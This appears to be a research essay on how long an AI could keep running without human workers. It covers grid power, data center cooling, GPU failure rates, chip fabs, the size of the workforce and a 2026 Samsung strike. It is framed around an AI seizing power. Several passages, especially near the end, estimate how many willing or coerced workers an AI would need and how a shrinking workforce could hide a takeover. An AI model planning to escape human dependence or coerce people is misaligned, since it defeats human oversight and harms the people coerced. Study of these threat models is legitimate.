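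Hydroelectric and solar plants need no fuel deliveries. Companies run many small hydroelectric plants with nobody on site, although crews visit to clear debris from the intakes and maintain the bearings. Solar panels have no bearings to maintain and can last for decades, but the inverters, which convert their output to the alternating current the grid uses, usually last 10 to 15 years. Most large solar farms also shut down when the grid fails. The off-grid AI that Steven Byrnes describes avoids this problem by using its own panels.

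### Power at the data center

Data centers prepare only for short blackouts. According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026), batteries usually take over instantly while the backup generators, most of which burn diesel, start up. Alternatives include hydrogen fuel cells, which Microsoft used to power a data center for 48 hours in 2023, and a battery that Meta is installing in New Mexico, which can supply 50 megawatts for four hours.

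A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Its generators would burn about 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 650,000 liters a day, which would fill about 22 tanker trucks. Few operators store more than a few days' worth.

The fuel would last much longer if the AI switched most of its servers off. At a site with 40 generators and enough fuel to run them all for two days, the AI could run one generator at a time for 80 days, with one-fortieth of the power. It could rotate the generators so that none ran too long without an oil change.

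Some AI companies generate their own power from gas, including xAI, which brought in turbines on trailers for its first data center in Memphis. Such a site would still have power when the grid collapsed. If it had many small turbines, it could lose several and continue with fewer servers for as long as gas kept arriving. Huang and colleagues also describe data centers next to their own solar farms and batteries, such as a project by Google and the energy developer Intersect Power. That design depends least on deliveries, so it would probably run longest without people.

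### Cooling

A data center with power and working chips still has to shut down if its cooling fails, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Air cooling can't handle much more than 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), while Huang and colleagues put AI racks at 30 to 100 kilowatts. Operators of such racks are therefore turning to liquid cooling, which adds pumps, valves and pipes that can fail.

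If the chillers stopped, a 100-kilowatt rack with 100 kilograms of water circulating through it would heat that water by 30 degrees Celsius in about two minutes. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the water would get one degree hotter about every four seconds. A larger tank would slow the warming. The servers would normally switch themselves off before the heat destroyed them, so most would work again if the cooling came back.

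Operators install spare equipment so that a data center can keep running when a machine fails. If a data hall needs four chillers and has five, and each fails once every two years on average, the first failure should come after about five months and the second after about eleven. The three remaining chillers would still provide three-quarters of the cooling needed, so the AI could shut down a quarter of its servers and keep running the rest.

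These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats chiller failures as independent. Real failures often have a common cause. In July 2026 ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026) reported that a power and cooling failure at a Dutch data center had disrupted Google's cloud service for 14 hours and 55 minutes. The chillers at a British hospital's data center failed during a record heat wave, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026). A heat wave strains every chiller at once, so a spare gives less protection than calculated.

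The building also has problems that develop more slowly. Filters clog, seals leak, and cooling systems that evaporate water need a constant supply, often from a city waterworks with its own staff. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a study of the Jean Zay supercomputer by French researchers, assumed that its cooling system would last 20 years and its power equipment 25, but those lifetimes depend on maintenance. Without it, a cooling system might last from weeks to about a year before the AI had to shut down much of the hall. This is one of the least certain estimates here, because nobody seems to have tested it.

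### What breaks in a server

A machine with eight GPUs also has processors, memory, network equipment and many cables. Google's engineers count over 100 replaceable parts in such a machine, and the whole machine stops when one of them fails. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair process. Monitoring software takes the faulty machine out of service and tests it for many hours. A diagnostic program then identifies the part most likely to be at fault, and a technician either unplugs and reconnects it or replaces it. The machine goes back to testing, and if several repairs fail, expert technicians take over.

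The program described by Wen and colleagues is itself an AI, and it reduced GPU machine downtime by 18.3 percent. Google has therefore automated much of the diagnosis but still needs someone to move the parts. Even plans for data centers in orbit, where a technician can't easily go, include repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) budgets for robot hours and a yearly supply of replacement parts.

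Many faults need no repair. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two very different figures: restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but could fix 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The share depends heavily on the hardware, the workload and what engineers count as a failure.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) provides an unusually complete record from a small system. Cao, Guo and colleagues bought 128 used V100 GPUs, a model from 2018, along with used motherboards and processors, and ran them for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight required replacing five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

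An AI could have handled those 50 resets itself. But the GPUs were in 16 servers. If each of the eight hardware failures had disabled a different server and nobody had replaced anything, half the servers would have been out of use by the end of the year, even though 127 of the 128 GPUs still worked.

### Working out a failure rate

The best-known figures on GPU failures come from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used 16,384 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72. These 220 interruptions amount to 1.34 per 100 GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 per 100 GPUs a year.

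Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in those 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions. The software could restart training, but it couldn't replace broken parts.

Meta's newer figures show a lower failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, that is about 10.5 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year. Faulty GPUs and their main memory caused 30 percent of these interruptions, which gives a rate of about 3 percent a year, compared with 9 percent for Llama 3.

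Some of this improvement might disappear without people. Salpekar and colleagues attribute it both to earlier fixes for particular faults and to the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An AI could also isolate bad GPUs, but without replacements it would have fewer left each time. The new job also had many more faults in other devices inside the servers, including some that involved GPUs.

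Other operators report much higher failure rates for their hardware as a whole. IBM's rate was 2 to 5 percent a month, and its suppliers had to repair many of the failures, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

### How a cluster shrinks

If a fraction *f* of the working hardware fails each year and nobody repairs it, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)*ᵗ*. The table applies this formula to the failure rates from Meta and IBM.

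| What the estimate counts | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, at the Llama 3 rate (9.1% a year) | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| GPUs, at Meta's newer rate (3.2% a year) | 97% | 91% | 85% |
| Servers with all eight GPUs working, at the newer rate | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Hardware, at IBM's lower rate (2% a month) | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| Hardware, at IBM's higher rate (5% a month) | 54% | 16% | 5% |

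The gap between the second and third rows shows how much computing power the AI could keep by using damaged servers. If one dead GPU disabled a whole server, the AI would lose more than half its servers in three years. If it could keep using the other seven GPUs, it would lose less than a tenth of its computing power to GPU faults. Software can work around some faults, but not a dead motherboard or power supply.

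The estimates could be too pessimistic because they count every GPU fault as permanent, although a reset would fix many of them. But they also assume a constant failure rate, which may be too optimistic because fans wear out, dust builds up and a failing cooling system makes everything hotter.

They also leave out faults that stop the whole system. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, an American supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Its servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, but the whole system had eight outages, or about one every 107 days. The causes were network and file system problems, maintenance, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply, not GPU faults. Engineers had to restart the system each time. An AI might do that remotely, but only if the computer it was running on was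 still working.

Networks are otherwise fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at Alibaba, 0.057 percent of server links and 0.051 percent of the switches at the top of racks fail each month. At those rates, about 3 percent of each would have failed after five years. Because a dead switch can cut off every server that depends on it, Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

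### Training and running copies

A large training run is much more fragile than these percentages suggest. Its GPUs usually work in step, so one fault stops them all until software restarts the job. Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a fault every 18 minutes and to take up to 10 minutes to restart. The cluster would then do useful work only 44 percent of the time. They divide the GPUs into groups so that the rest can continue while one group recovers, which raises the figure to 80 percent.

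An AI whose only goal was to keep running could avoid most of this problem. Each copy of a model needs only one server or a few, so a fault stops that copy and not the others. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) tracked about 150 copies of various models on 918 Nvidia GPUs for 18 weeks. The copies restarted 5,762 times in total, or about 46 times a day, but half of the restarts took less than three and a half minutes. Restarting used about 0.1 percent of the cluster's total GPU time, and the engineers recorded three incidents in which they had to reset GPUs.

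Based on the third row of the table, an AI with 1,000 copies, each on its own server, might have about 770 left after a year and 270 after five. The group would think more slowly but could carry on. If the AI needed to train a better version of itself to solve its problems, it would be better off doing so early, while most of its hardware still worked.

### How long a GPU lasts

AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, while some critics of the AI industry claim three at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, software engineer Sean Goedecke traced the shorter figure to a social media post in which an anonymous investor quoted an anonymous Google employee's guess.

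Better evidence suggests that GPUs last longer. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 18,688 GPUs and ran for nearly seven years. In its best-cooled section, over 95 percent of the GPUs survived three years, according to Goedecke. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90 percent in the coolest positions to just over 60 percent in the warmest, equivalent to losing about 2 to 8 percent a year. That is close to the range from Meta's data. But *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* records that engineers had to rework the GPU assemblies or circuit boards three times, so Titan's GPUs reached this age with human help.

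Nvidia's finance chief said that GPUs the company had shipped six years earlier were still fully in use, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Nvidia has an interest in reassuring buyers, but the used GPUs bought by Cao and colleagues support its claim. At Jean Zay, operators use GPUs heavily for five or six years and then give them lighter work for several more.

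Five to seven years is a reasonable estimate of how long a data center keeps a GPU, but GPUs can physically work for longer. Owners often replace chips that aren't broken. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a site has limited power, an old chip can become worthless because a new one would earn far more from the same electricity. An AI that couldn't get new chips wouldn't have this reason to discard old ones.

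The nearest thing to a test of a data center without people began in 2018, when Microsoft sank a sealed one off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. TechRadar reported that eight of its 855 servers failed, and Microsoft put the failure rate at one-eighth of that on land. Microsoft's researchers suspected that the servers did better because the nitrogen inside the container was less corrosive than ordinary air and because nobody was there to bump into the equipment.

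The experiment suggests that a data center designed to run without technicians could lose hardware very slowly. But this one used ordinary servers rather than racks of hot AI accelerators, and it was surrounded by cold seawater. People on land also supplied its electricity and managed its software throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long its power would have lasted without them.

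### How many people do this work

There is no official count of the people who keep AI running. The US Census Bureau found about 501,000 data center jobs in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016, but many of them are in offices. The consulting firm PwC counted about 604,000 jobs for the same year, and 4.7 million when it added jobs at suppliers and at the businesses where these workers spend their wages. PwC did the study for the Data Center Coalition, a lobby group that benefits from high job counts when its members ask states for tax breaks.

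Estimates for skilled trades need similar care. Associated Builders and Contractors, which represents construction employers, said its industry had to attract 349,000 more workers in 2026. Its members want more training and easier hiring, so they benefit from claims of a shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has less at stake, counted about 819,000 electricians in 2024, most of whom never work on a data center.

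Keeping existing power and data center hardware running in the US probably takes hundreds of thousands of people, not millions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts fewer than 50,000 people who operate power plants or dispatch electricity, and a little over 120,000 who install and repair power lines. Gas workers, plant mechanics and data center technicians would add to this. The US Department of Energy reported 8.35 million energy jobs in 2023, but its definition includes people who make cars and insulate houses. Building new data centers and making replacement chips takes many more people than running existing hardware.

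### Running time, layer by layer

The failure rates for servers, networks and GPUs were measured, as was the speed of the Iberian collapse. The claims about unattended grids, power plants and cooling are inferred from fuel stocks, maintenance schedules and how the equipment works. These inferences matter most, because power and cooling would almost certainly fail long before the chips did. Having its own solar panels and batteries would therefore extend an AI's running time more than having another warehouse of GPUs.

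| Layer | Estimated running time without people on site | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with empty control rooms | Hours to days | Inferred |
| Grid that an AI controls remotely | Days to weeks | Inferred |
| Backup diesel generators | 2 days at full power, 80 days at one-fortieth | Calculated from an assumed fuel stock |
| On-site gas plant | Days to months | Inferred from its fuel supply |
| Cooling | Weeks to about a year | Inferred, very uncertain |
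| Servers | About half still intact after 3 years | Calculated from measured failure rates |
| On-site solar panels and batteries | Several years, with declining output | Inferred from normal service lives |
| Individual GPUs | 7 to 21 years until half have failed | Calculated, if failure rates stay constant |

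## What it takes to make new chips without today's workforce

An AI with a steady supply of power might run for many years on the chips it already had, but it would have to make new ones to replace them or to grow. Making chips takes many more people, in many more countries, than running a data center, and some of those people know things that nobody has written down.

### From quartz to server

Making an accelerator takes two kinds of quartz. Fairly ordinary quartz supplies the silicon. Smelter workers heat it with carbon in electric furnaces, and chemical plants purify the result until it has fewer than one foreign atom per billion. Only a few companies reach this purity, including Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in Michigan. The much rarer quartz from Spruce Pine is made into the crucibles in which wafer makers melt the silicon. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies that mine it, Sibelco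 and The Quartz Corp, in September 2024. Both resumed production within weeks, but they needed crews to restore power and clear the roads.

A wafer maker dips a small crystal into molten silicon and slowly draws out a much larger one, which it slices into wafers and polishes. Five companies make most of the world's wafers: Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. Software controls the furnace while the crystal grows, but workers load the silicon, fit new crucibles and clean the furnace afterwards.

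The wafers then go to a fab. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its annual report for 2025 lists five major suppliers for each of five groups of materials: wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies.

An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months. Machines coat it, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern and measure the result, then repeat the cycle for the next layer. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers, and it depends on Zeiss for their mirrors and Trumpf for their lasers. ASML's field engineers replace the part that produces the tin droplets, swap mirrors that the tin has dirtied, and realign the machine. An AI could tell from the data that a mirror was dirty, but someone would still have to open the machine and change it. Applied Materials, Lam Research,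 Tokyo Electron and KLA make many of the other machines and also keep engineers near the fabs.

Accelerators also need very fast memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the most advanced kind. They can't easily meet demand from AI. PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* describes plans for a large expansion.

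TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side in one package, so data can pass between them quickly. This step depends on Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company known for the seasoning MSG, which makes nearly all of the insulating film in the small boards beneath high-end processors.

Finally, companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build the servers. Workers fit the boards, plug in cables and attach cooling hoses. According to *Samsung to use humanoid robots and agentic AI* (Folowosele, 2026), Foxconn announced in October 2025 that humanoid robots would start assembling AI servers within six months. The announcement is weak evidence of how many workers the robots can replace.

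Some of these steps could continue without one of the companies that do them. If one wafer maker closed, the other four could make up part of the shortage, but no other company could take over from ASML.

### How much of a fab runs without people

In a modern fab, vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes, so people rarely carry them. Software routes each box. TSMC reports that it has extended this transport system to connect separate fab areas, and that it uses AI to schedule machines, detect faults and inspect wafers for defects.

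People still do most of the maintenance on chipmaking machines. SEMICON Taiwan's *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics* summarizes a talk by Russell Dover of Lam Research. It describes fabs where nobody needs to intervene at the front of a production machine, while maintenance at the back has had "little to no automation". Maintenance workers inspect the machine, replace worn parts and recalibrate it. Lam has begun to give some of these tasks to *cobots*, robots that work alongside people.

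In 2026, SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, published a white paper on automating this maintenance. More than 97 percent of the logistics for machine components isn't designed for robots, according to Shim in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*. SEMI also found that companies take more than eight years on average to go from recognizing the need for common standards to using them in a fab. It attributes this delay to machine design, incompatible data and unsuitable packaging, and says technology isn't the obstacle.

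SEMI develops standards, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But if the conclusion is right, an AI maintaining a fab would need either machines that robots can work on or robots with hands good enough for the existing machines, but it wouldn't need a scientific breakthrough. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* describes current maintenance automation as confined to isolated pilot projects.

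SK Hynix and Samsung have announced more ambitious targets for 2030. SK Hynix wants a fab that runs itself. One of its vice presidents said AI had already cut the time for work such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*, but that doesn't show how many people the company could do without. Samsung wants unmanned fabs, a goal that Wccftech's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* connects to a dispute over bonuses. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) reported the company's plan for humanoid robots that inspect fab equipment. If SEMI's eight years began in 2026, the average company would get there in 2034, so the Korean companies would have to move about twice as fast.

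A fab that had automated everything except maintenance would not run for long without people. Suppose it needs 100 kinds of machine and has five of each, and each machine has a 50 percent chance of stopping for hands-on maintenance within a month. The chance that all five machines of one kind stop is 1 in 32. The chance that every kind still has at least one working machine after a month is (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 4 percent. Real machines vary a great deal, but losing all five of any one kind would stop production.

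### Whether an AI could learn what the workers know

Even dexterous robots would need the expertise of a fab's workers. Much of this expertise is *tacit knowledge*, which workers have learned by practice and never written down. AI Impacts notes that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience.

In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee imagined everyone in the chip industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan look after very specific things, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

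Small mistakes matter because a chip has to survive every step. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.99 percent of the chips undamaged, about 90 percent work at the end. At 99.9 percent per step, the share of usable chips, called the *yield*, drops to 37 percent. A new team could follow the textbooks closely and still ruin most of its chips through faults that an experienced engineer would have recognized.

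Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) similarly estimate in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that restoring advanced chip production from zero would take decades. They don't explain how they reached this estimate, and starting from zero might include rebuilding the factories, which are still standing in Timothy Lee's scenario.

The first of Cotra's two answers is that AI systems will already have learned the work, because companies will pay to automate it. Labor shortages give them a strong motive. Morales (2026) reports in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* that the United States could be short of up to 157,000 chip workers by 2030 despite six-figure salaries. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, fears that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave too few engineers and technicians, Focus Taiwan reported. A company that can't find enough workers may need automation to open new fabs.

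Chipmakers are also recording what their employees know. TSMC has had a system for registering trade secrets since 2013, and it contained 656,387 by the end of 2025. SK Hynix uses its engineers' judgments as data for its factory AI. According to the market research firm TrendForce, it has also tied the performance targets of staff who approve new equipment to the successful use of AI software. These employees have a direct incentive to help AI learn their work.

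The number of registered secrets shows that TSMC has written down a great deal, but not how much it has left out. An engineer might record the correct pressure for a machine but forget to mention the faint noise that means a pump is about to fail. If the factory had microphones, an AI might learn to recognize that noise from the recordings and years of maintenance records.

Cotra also responds that future AI will be much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Faster thinking would help less here than in software, because a wafer takes about three months to get through a fab. An AI that had to see finished chips before changing its methods could run only four rounds of experiments a year, so 30 rounds would take seven and a half years. It could learn much faster by trying many settings in each round and testing single steps, some of which take only hours. It would also need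 working measurement machines and a supply of pure materials throughout.

An AI that could maintain its power and cooling might survive even if Lee's estimate is right. If restarting the fabs took 30 years, 6 to 38 percent of its GPUs would still work by then, at the failure rates derived from Meta's data. The AI would be much smaller, but it could keep working on the restart.

Lee and Cotra also describe different situations. In Lee's thought experiment, the experts vanish before anyone has learned from them. Cotra forecasts what AI might know after companies have spent ten years trying to automate these jobs. Both could be right if an AI that lost the workers today would need decades, and one that lost them in 2036 would need only months.

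### TSMC's move to Arizona

No company has lost its whole workforce and tried to start again, but TSMC has moved its know-how to another country. It first tried this in 1996, when it set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington State, with three customers. Operations took four years to stabilize, and even then profit margins were 20 to 25 percent lower than on the same products in Taiwan, according to Patel and colleagues.

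TSMC announced a much larger project in Arizona in 2020 and began building the next year. It planned to start production in 2024, then postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, but the first fab began large-scale production in late 2024.

TSMC moved people to Arizona as well as machines. It sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers on three-year assignments that were close to ending in May 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). In Business Phoenix's *TSMC's People‑First Strategy Is Reshaping Arizona's Talent Landscape* puts the Arizona workforce at 3,000. If that figure includes the engineers on assignment, about one employee in three came from Taiwan. TSMC also brought construction companies it had worked with in Taiwan for years.

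Groups of engineers also travel from Arizona to Taiwan to learn TSMC's two newer manufacturing processes, 3nm and 2nm, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (2025). Workers who have mastered one generation of chips evidently still need training for the next.

In October 2024, the yield at TSMC's Arizona fab was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024). The Arizona business lost about $1.25 billion over four years, then made a profit of NT$16.14 billion (roughly US$500 million). It now makes 100 million chips a year for Apple, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

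Patel and colleagues explain why the Arizona yield is less impressive than it looks. TSMC had already used the same process in Taiwan for more than two years and had worked out the best settings. Most of the early Arizona chips were also small, around 100 square millimeters, whereas Nvidia's largest GPUs are close to 800.

A large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects land at random, the share of chips without any is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the chip's area in square centimeters. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90 percent of 1-square-centimeter chips would have no defects, but only about 45 percent of 8-square-centimeter chips would. Manufacturers can salvage some defective GPUs by switching off the faulty part. Still, a high yield on phone chips, which are smaller, is weak evidence that a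 fab could make accelerators equally well.

Arizona also lacks the suppliers that surround TSMC in Taiwan. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, says the company can get anything it needs in Taiwan within an hour. In Arizona it buys gases from an outside company, Linde, instead of running its own system. Patel and colleagues report that an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers, and they cite an estimate that the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. An outage like this can ruin wafers even if the fab's own workers make no mistakes.

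TSMC is getting faster with practice. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's second Arizona fab was due to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026. TSMC aims to begin production there in the second half of 2027.

The first fab took about four years from the start of construction to large-scale production, even with experts on site and a process that already worked. Some of that time was unrelated to know-how, since permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. AI might also avoid much of the training, because TSMC has to train each engineer separately, while an AI company could copy what one system had learned to all its other systems overnight.

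TSMC's experience in Arizona gives no reason to think an AI could rediscover the work on its own, because TSMC still employed people who could teach it to new workers. An AI that wanted to run fabs would do far better to learn from the workers while they were still there.

### How many people the whole stack needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Lee didn't dispute this, but they disagree about how far the number could fall. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people handling the remaining tasks, as they do in the most automated factories today. She asked Lee whether this might require only thousands of people. He said no. He didn't know whether the number was millions or hundreds of millions, but thought jobs in mines, forests and crawl spaces would add up to far more than thousands.

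Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the stack has 50,000 sites, including mines, chemical plants, substations and warehouses, and robots do all the work except for occasional problems that need one person. Keeping one person on duty at each site day and night takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. The stack would need 250,000 people, though most would have little to do.

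To reduce the total to 5,000 people, the AI would have to leave 98 percent of those sites unstaffed. Traveling crews could help where a fault can wait. If one crew looked after 20 sites, the total would fall to 12,500. But a crew that takes two days to reach a chemical plant would be little help with a leaking valve.

Cotra says it matters a great deal whether an AI would need a million workers, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because it could find a few thousand willing or coerced workers much more easily than millions. Suppose one adult in 10,000 would knowingly work for an AI that had seized power. With nearly six billion adults in the world, that would be almost 600,000 people, enough to fill only about 3 percent of 20 million jobs but almost 600 times as many as 1,000 jobs would require. The AI could direct those without the right skills through earpieces.

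Coercion also becomes easier as fewer workers are needed. An AI would need an enormous police force to control 20 million workers across every continent, but it could keep 1,000 in a single guarded town if the remaining jobs were close together. Everyone else's refusal to cooperate would then matter much less. A takeover could therefore become much easier years before AI was self-sufficient, and the shrinking workforce might look like ordinary productivity gains.

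This is why Cotra wants a map of the AI production stack. It would show how many people are indispensable, how many machines and power plants a population of millions of AIs needs, and which tasks people and robots do at each step. She suggests first finding out how automated TSMC and the power industry are.

### Where the stack ends

Anyone mapping the workers that chipmaking depends on would have to decide whom to leave out. Job estimates for TSMC's Arizona site alone vary widely. TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs at its first three fabs. For the larger project it now plans, Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) gives figures of more than 18,000 employees on site, 20,000 indirect jobs and 40,000 construction jobs. The White House promised more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona*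 (2026).

These figures are all forecasts from people who want them to be high. None of them measures the smallest staff that could keep the fab producing, which is the number that would matter to an AI.

A rough count of all the workers AI depends on also changes greatly when indirect jobs are included. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that the chip industry directly employed more than two million people in 2021, though most of them worked on chips for products other than AI. Adding workers in data centers, power, mining and construction, and leaving out those who have nothing to do with AI, might give three million worldwide, but this figure is an assumption. PwC's count of American data center jobs grew almost eightfold once it added indirect jobs, and the same ratio would turn three million into about 24 million.

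| Whom the count includes | Rough number of people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's employees | 83,000 | Company figure |
| People who keep US power and data centers running | Hundreds of thousands | Estimated from job statistics |
| Direct workers across the AI production stack worldwide | 3 million | Assumed |
| The same workers, their suppliers and the businesses that serve them | 24 million | Assumed number, multiplied by PwC's ratio |

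Cotra's guess of tens of millions is therefore reasonable if it includes the people who feed, house and supply the workers, but it could be about ten times too high if it includes only those who work directly on the stack.

Many workers also serve AI and the rest of the economy at once. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers. If accelerators took up a quarter of its work, AI could still need nearly all of its employees rather than a quarter of them (about 21,000), because a fab that lost three-quarters of its staff might produce nothing at all.

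Backup suppliers cause the opposite problem, because testing each one separately can make them all look unnecessary. If either of the two quartz companies at Spruce Pine could supply the chip industry alone, an AI could lose the workers at one of them without much harm, but losing both would be a disaster. A single total would hide this, so the map would have to show which workers can replace one another.

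Which workers an AI would need to replace also depends on how long it had to run without them. It would need to replace the people who dispatch electricity within hours or days, and fab maintenance workers once it needed new chips. It might manage for 20 years without the professors who train chemical engineers. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires AIs to keep multiplying indefinitely, so to meet it they would eventually have to replace all of these workers.

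A robot that replaced a fab technician would also end the AI's need for the farmers, doctors and builders who supported that technician. If PwC's ratio held, replacing 100,000 technicians could reduce the number of people the AI depends on by nearly 800,000, minus the people needed to make and repair the robots. Counting only jobs inside fabs and data centers would miss most of that reduction.

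## Whether workers can use their position as leverage

The workers AI needs have leverage only if their work is essential and replacements are scarce. A strike also has to hurt the other side before the strikers run out of money, and enough workers have to stop at once, because a mechanic who walks out of a power plant alone loses a day's pay without gaining any leverage.

In 2026 workers at Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, came close to testing all of this in the chip industry.

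### The dispute at Samsung

Samsung makes about a third of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers, and is one of three makers of the stacked memory in AI accelerators. Demand from AI raised its operating profit almost eightfold in the first quarter of 2026, and its workers wanted a share. According to *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026), their precedent was a September 2025 agreement by a rival, SK Hynix, to give its staff 10 percent of its operating profit for ten years, with no cap on bonuses. Forecasts of SK Hynix's 2026 profit implied bonuses of more than $460,000 per worker.

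Samsung capped bonuses at half of base salary. Its unions demanded an end to the cap, 15 percent of operating profit and a 7 percent raise. Management offered about 13 percent of profit, but for 2026 only.

Samsung Electronics' largest union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026 (JURIST, *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*). That was almost 60 percent of the workforce. Workers were just as essential during an earlier strike in July 2024, but too few of them took part. About 6,000 walked out, and Samsung reported no disruption to production (Morris, 2024, *Thousands of Samsung workers are striking indefinitely*). They returned in August with the talks still deadlocked (Jie, 2024, *Samsung’s unionized workers to return to work but continue guerrilla strikes*).

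On April 23, 2026, about 40,000 workers rallied outside Samsung's chip plants in Pyeongtaek, and many then skipped the night shift. The union said that memory chip output fell 18 percent during that shift and that output of foundry chips, which Samsung makes to other companies' designs, fell 58 percent (Jin 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*). Samsung declined to comment.

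These figures measure wafers moved through the fabs, not finished chips lost, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026). Samsung runs three shifts a day, so if the other two were normal, the memory lines moved only about 6 percent fewer wafers than usual that day. A long strike would probably have done more damage per day, because machines would have stopped one by one without maintenance.

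### How much a strike could have done

The Samsung union planned to strike for 18 days from May 21. Estimates of the cost ranged from less than 1 trillion won (about $670 million) to 100 trillion won. The low estimate, from TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026), is based on memory production slowing by 5 percent, and the high one on every chip line shutting down.

Analysts expected the strike to remove 3 to 4 percent of the world's DRAM supply, and restarting the lines could have taken another two or three weeks. If supply had run 4 percent short for all 39 days, the world would have lost about a day and a half of DRAM supply. Stocks covered four to six weeks of demand. AI companies would have paid more for memory and might have delayed some new data centers, but their existing servers would have kept running.

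Samsung also had time to prepare. A week before the strike date, it began putting fewer new wafers into its fabs and prioritizing the stacked memory that AI needs, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026). The strike would therefore have harmed production of this memory less than that of Samsung's other chips.

Some workers would also have had to stay on the job during a strike. On May 18 a court ordered the unions to maintain normal staffing for safety systems and for work that protects wafers and equipment. Each union would have had to pay 100 million won (about $67,000) for every day it disobeyed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*. Samsung wanted about 7,000 of its 78,000 chip workers to stay. The union thought fewer would be enough because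 the court allowed weekend staffing levels (Kim, 2026, *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*).

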